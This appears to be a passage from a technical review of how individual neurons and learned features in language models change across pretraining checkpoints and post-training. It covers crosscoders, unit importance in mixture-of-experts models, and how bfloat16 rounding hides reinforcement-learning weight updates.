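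Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on snapshots of Pythia models in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026). Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones came later. The paper divides training into a first phase, in which the model learns the statistics of the text, and a second, in which it forms most of its features. The features also measurably affected how well the model did at tasks.

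In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2026), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut studied when a feature starts to matter for a grammatical task. They used sets of three checkpoints between which performance and representations had changed considerably. Their measure compares a feature's effect on the output at one checkpoint with its effect at the others. For example, a feature with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would have 60% of its total effect at the last checkpoint. With this measure, they could distinguish features that emerged, persisted or lost their importance.

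Wilam reports that these features consolidated over pretraining, whereas his carrier sets never settled. He suggests that the information used by later parts of the model consolidates while the units that carry it keep changing. That is plausible, but the studies used different models. A crosscoder is also built to find features that several checkpoints share, so some of the apparent stability may come from the method.

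SAE-Track, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one sparse autoencoder per checkpoint, starting each from the trained autoencoder of the previous checkpoint. This saves most of the training that starting from scratch would need, and it lets a feature keep its index across checkpoints, as a unit does. Unlike a crosscoder's features, these can change what they respond to, and Xu and colleagues describe some that responded to a single token early on and to a broader concept later. Feature directions also drifted during training. If a direction changes a lot between two checkpoints, the same index may end up with a different feature, which is hard to distinguish from a change in what the original feature responds to.

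### Errors that learned features add

A unit's activation is the exact number the model uses, whereas a learned feature is part of an approximation that can leave out something important. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction typically made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Autoencoders may have improved since, but a crosscoder has the harder task of reconstructing activations from many checkpoints with one set of features.

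What the crosscoder fails to reconstruct can also differ between checkpoints. If the reconstruction is good late in training but poor early on, features will seem to appear when the crosscoder becomes able to describe them. The sparsity penalty adds another bias. It grows with the length of every writing vector, so it can reduce a feature's weak presence at an early checkpoint to zero and make the feature look new at the next one.

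Sparse autoencoders can also find features in an untrained network, where random weights pass on structure from the text. The usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these features from ones the network has learned, so a study of how features form needs the checkpoint at step 0 as a control. Retraining the crosscoder with another seed would show which features depend on its random initialization.

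The argument for using features despite these errors was that individual units respond to too many unrelated things to be interpreted. Arora, Wu and colleagues weakened that argument in January 2026 when they found that MLP units are as sparse a basis as learned features. They tested verb agreement and a task in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. In the second task, small groups of units carried out separate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

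Sparsity on a task doesn't guarantee that each unit has one meaning, and these models were fully trained. Units at early checkpoints may mix more or fewer meanings. Still, for a study that follows a known behaviour through training, there is no longer a general reason to assume that learned features will give a shorter or cleaner account than units.

### Exact identity or a better object

The extra computation for features is modest next to pretraining but large next to reading units. Take a crosscoder for one layer with 2,000 coordinates, 32,000 features and 35 checkpoints. It has

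2 × 35 × 2,000 × 32,000 ≈ 4.5 billion weights

which is three times as many as OpenCoder-1.5B itself. Training it on 100 million tokens, including the forward passes through all 35 checkpoints, would take about as much computation as 350 steps of OpenCoder's training. Reading the units on a probe set of one million tokens takes about three.

| | Unit | Crosscoder feature | Feature from one autoencoder per checkpoint |
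|---|---|---|---|
| Identity between checkpoints | Exact, from the index | Imposed by joint training | Matched afterwards or inherited |
| Extra training | None | One large crosscoder | One autoencoder per checkpoint |
| Can change what it responds to | Yes | No, appears as several features | Yes |
| Covers properties spread over many units | Only in part | Yes, if reconstructed | Yes, if reconstructed |

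A unit's index identifies it exactly and requires no extra training, but the unit may carry only part of what interests the researcher. A feature may be closer to that property, but finding it takes extra training and its identity is uncertain. Units are better for testing recursive generalization, because the claim concerns what a single unit picks up over time. A crosscoder is better for finding when a property shared by many units appears.

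Training a crosscoder on an MLP's hidden activations instead of the residual stream can also combine the two. Each writing vector dᵢₜ then has one entry per unit, so its largest entries show which units carry feature i at checkpoint t. In OpenCoder, this could show whether the units in the for-loop set change because one stable feature moves to other units. If so, the feature's vector would keep its length while its largest entries shifted to different units. If the set instead contains several features that appear and disappear, their vectors would grow and shrink at different checkpoints.

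## How do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change units?

Most of the records discussed so far come from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then post-train the resulting base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. These stages are short compared with pretraining but can change a model's behaviour considerably. They could do this by giving units new roles or by changing how strongly the model uses their existing roles.

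### Units inside experts

In the mixture-of-experts models mentioned earlier, a router sends each token to a few of a block's experts. The block then adds up their outputs, each multiplied by the weight the router gave that expert.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* follows units of such models through both pretraining and post-training. One of the models, OLMoE, has 64 experts with 1,024 units each in every one of its 16 layers, or about a million units in all. The importance of a unit is

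I = ‖w_out‖ √(Σₜ (p(t) a(t))²)

where a(t) is its activation on token t, p(t) is the routing weight of its expert (zero if the token goes elsewhere) and w_out is its outgoing weight vector. Suppose two tokens reach the expert with routing weights of 0.5 and 0.25, and the unit's activations are 2 and 4. Both products are 1, so with an outgoing vector of length 3 the importance is 3√2, or about 4.2.

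Unlike the dormancy score, this one doesn't change when a unit's weights are rescaled. But it can also stay the same when a unit starts responding to different tokens, as can other summary statistics.

The researchers scored all units at 34 pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE and seven of OpenMoE, and at the released post-training stages of OLMoE and a third model, Instella. For each of eleven domains, such as code, medicine and law, they used the same 64 documents throughout, and they correlated the rankings within each layer. An expert's importance is the sum of its units' scores. The first-to-last values in the table are means over domains and layers, and the other values are medians.

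| Checkpoints compared | Model | Units | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in pretraining | OLMoE | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Neighbours in pretraining | OpenMoE | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| First and last in pretraining | OLMoE | 0.337 | 0.433 |
| First and last in pretraining | OpenMoE | 0.450 | 0.526 |
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning | OLMoE | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning | Instella | 0.853 | 0.915 |
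| Before and after preference training | OLMoE | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Before and after preference training | Instella | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Preference-trained and final model | OLMoE | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Preference-trained and final model | Instella | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Over the whole pretraining run, the ranking of experts changes almost as much as the ranking of units, although experts look stable from one checkpoint to the next. Some of the gap between the two columns is expected, because gains and losses partly cancel in a sum over a thousand units. Experts would therefore look steadier than units even if every unit changed independently.

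A unit's importance can also change merely because the router sends its expert more or fewer tokens. To check this, the researchers picked 267 cases, each a pair of neighbouring checkpoints in one domain and layer. In each case, moving at most 5% of the tokens between experts would account for the change in the experts' loads, yet the correlation for units was below 0.90. On new text, 231 of these cases still met both conditions. Units evidently change even when the loads are steady, though the experts may still receive different tokens, since two experts could swap tokens one for one.

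The ranking changed, but the degree of specialisation hardly did. After 20 billion tokens, OLMoE's most important 6.25% of units overlapped by 71% for two samples from the same domain and by 21% for samples from different domains. The gap stayed between 48 and 52 points until the end of post-training. Different units became important for medicine, but they remained about as distinct from the units for law. Because the earliest checkpoint already had the full gap, determining how much of it comes from training would require a measurement at step 0.

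The researchers also removed the top 10% of units for one domain at a time from six finished models. Without the units for code, the models solved at most 0.4% of the problems in two programming tests, while removing a random 10% of units lowered scores by at most 16 points on any test. However, the researchers tested each model only on the domain whose units they had removed, so the set for code may include units that the model needs for any text.

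### Why post-training looks so stable

Across all post-training stages, the median correlation for units is 0.997 to 0.998. It is this high because the two later stages, which make up two thirds of the data, changed almost nothing. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, changed Instella's ranking about as much as the typical interval between pretraining checkpoints changed OpenMoE's. It also changed the ranking more than either of the two stages before it in Instella's training, with a mean correlation of 0.849 compared with 0.917 and 0.930.

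These figures are hard to compare with those from pretraining because the amounts of training differ. Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average in both models. Post-training stages usually involve far less text and smaller learning rates, so the ranking may persist through preference training only because the weights hardly move. OLMoE's ranking had probably become steadier before post-training began. In a separate second stage of pretraining, the mean correlation over 80 billion tokens was 0.986, compared with 0.933 between neighbouring checkpoints in the first stage. No single run covers the whole history, since OpenMoE and Instella are different models and OLMoE's two main series come from different releases.

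A fairer test would be to continue pretraining the base model for as many steps as fine-tuning takes, at the same learning rate, and compare both resulting models with the base model. If the ranking of units by importance changed equally in both, the content of the example answers would have no special effect on that ranking.

### The report that few weights change

The effect of reinforcement learning seemed clearer in the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it included preference training. This stage left 69–96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

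Changing a small share of the weights can still change many units, because the changes reached nearly every weight matrix. In a model with 4,096 residual coordinates, a gated unit has three vectors of 4,096 weights, or 12,288 in total. If a fifth of all weights change and the changes are evenly spread, about 2,460 of the unit's weights change.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the fully trained ones on every test, and more than 90% of their weights had the same values. In one run, by their count, 72% of the weights never received an update.

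### A weight that moves but looks unchanged

Later work disputes that count because of how programs store weights. Bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, has one bit for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude and seven for the digits, so it can represent only 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next.

*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a median weight size of 0.025 in a model with 1.5 billion weights. This value lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/64 ÷ 128, or about 0.000122, apart.

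1. The stored weight is 0.025024, and the next value up is 0.025146. The weight rounds up only after it has risen by more than half the spacing, 0.000061.
2. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.000001, one step moves the weight by about 0.000001. The result rounds back to 0.025024.
3. After 61 steps in the same direction, the weight still rounds to 0.025024.
4. Step 62 crosses the halfway point, and the stored value jumps to 0.025146, about twice as far as the weight has really moved.

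At a learning rate 20 times as high, four steps would be enough. Supervised fine-tuning usually takes larger steps than reinforcement learning, so it would appear to change more weights even if both updated all of them. The size of the weight also matters, because the values that can be stored are closer together for smaller weights. For a weight of 0.0003, they are close enough that a single step of 0.000001 changes the stored value.

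Small updates can add up in this way only if the program keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, a more precise 4-byte format, and rounds them just for computing. Without a master copy, every step would start from 0.025024, and the weight would never change. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) is about this permanent loss in models that control robots.

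*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same updates in several formats during reinforcement learning of a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights.

| Format | Weights that differ after an update |
|---|---|
| FP32, 4 bytes | 99.46% |
| FP16, 2 bytes with 10 bits for the digits | 2.43% |
| Bfloat16, 2 bytes with 7 bits for the digits | 0.61% |
| FP8, 1 byte | 0.07% |

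Even in bfloat16, 98% of the experts' weight matrices had at least one changed weight at each of ten successive updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. It is therefore unlikely that 72% of weights really receive no updates in a typical run.

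Rounding can also explain why training only the changed weights worked so well. If a model computes with rounded weights, freezing a weight whose rounded value would never change does not affect its output.

### How much rounding explains

The original count also missed changes in small weights, because Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that this rule would count 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although bfloat16, which records small weights most finely, has more than 100 values between them. With a stricter rule and a partly different set of models, they found that 36–92% of weights kept their stored value through reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–19% through supervised fine-tuning.

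They don't think that rounding alone accounts for the difference. In five runs from the same base model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights in one layer's MLP had a Jaccard index of about 0.58, compared with 0.44 expected by chance. From this and other tests, they conclude that the pretrained network influences which weights reinforcement learning changes. But the chance figure assumes that all weights in a matrix are equally likely to change, whereas rounding makes small weights more likely to change in every run. Repeating the comparison among weights of similar size would show how much of the extra overlap is not due to rounding.

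Many unchanged weights after a long run aren't conclusive evidence either. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 3,000 steps in random directions would typically move a weight by 0.000001 × √3,000, or about 0.000055, which is still less than the 0.000061 needed in the example.

Hidden updates matter for learning. Nazemi and colleagues tried stochastic rounding, which rounds a weight up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. After one step, the weight in the example would round up with probability 0.000001/0.000122, or about 0.8%. Most such weights would still look unchanged, but the average change over thousands of them would be right. Models trained this way reached a given reward in fewer rounds than models trained with ordinary rounding, and about as quickly as models trained in FP16.

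When researchers record units, rounding is a problem only for the weights, because activations computed from a bfloat16 checkpoint are the same ones the model produces when it runs in that format. To follow a unit's weights through reinforcement learning, researchers need the master copy, which takes twice as much storage as the bfloat16 checkpoint.

### The same units before and after tuning

Studies that compare single units before and after post-training give conflicting results. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the 200 most important units for a task in a base model and in its instruction-tuned version. For naming capitals, the two sets shared 14.5% of their units in Llama-3.2-1B and 29% in Qwen2.5-3B. For verb agreement, they shared 19.5% and 12%, respectively. Chance overlap would be well under 1%, so some units persist, but tuning appears to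 replace most of them while keeping the important units similarly spread across layers.

This result could be consistent with OLMoE's correlation of 0.97. The top units can change even when the rank correlation is high, as in the earlier example of ten units, where two of the top three changed although the correlation was 0.90. The methods also select units by different criteria. The mixture-of-experts score measures a unit's total contribution on a kind of text, which can stay the same while the unit stops distinguishing one prompt from another. Without a noise floor, it is also unclear how much of the turnover in the 200 units is real.

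Other sets of units seem to last longer. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* identifies small sets of units whose removal makes a model collapse. It reports that the sets found before and after tuning overlap strongly in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, but that many of the units changed in Gemma 3. According to *H-Neurons* (2025), the units associated with false statements in tuned models are already present in the base models. Existing units can also become more specialised. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) finds that units linked to one concept became more numerous and more selective in OLMo 3 between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning.

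Some units matter for a tuned behaviour only as a group. In *Weight Patching* (2026), ablating a fairly small group of units early in the mechanism made instruction following collapse abruptly, though no single unit accounted for the behaviour. Units later in the mechanism had effects that were closer to additive.

### New roles or a different weighting

Researchers who study models' behaviour also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes both sides. Some researchers find that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give good answers that the base model could already produce in enough attempts. Others report that long training leads to solutions the base model doesn't find even when sampled many times.

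Most of the evidence from inside the models favours a change in weighting, but it comes largely from attention heads and learned features rather than single neurons. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose between a claim in the prompt and what they learned in training. In three model families, instruction tuning changed the choices but preserved the circuit of attention heads behind them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows the same features over 13 checkpoints and finds gradual change, concentrated in about ten of them. Those that grew stronger respond mostly to formatting and to the steps of an argument. In small models trained on one logical task, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) likewise finds that reinforcement learning changes which features dominate without adding or removing information about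 the concepts tested.

The effect of reinforcement learning on attention heads may depend on the base model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly improves existing pathways, but many more attention heads became active late in training in Llama-3.2 than in Qwen2.5-Math. The paper suggests that Llama-3.2 started with weaker mathematical abilities and had more to learn.

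Re-weighting is therefore the better general explanation for now, though the low overlap between the sets of 200 units means that some units may have taken on new roles. Researchers could test a single unit by correlating its activations on a fixed probe set before and after tuning. A high correlation would suggest re-weighting, and a low one would suggest a new role. That new role could come from changes in the unit's own weights or in the inputs it receives from earlier layers. Running the tuned unit on inputs recorded from the base model would show which.
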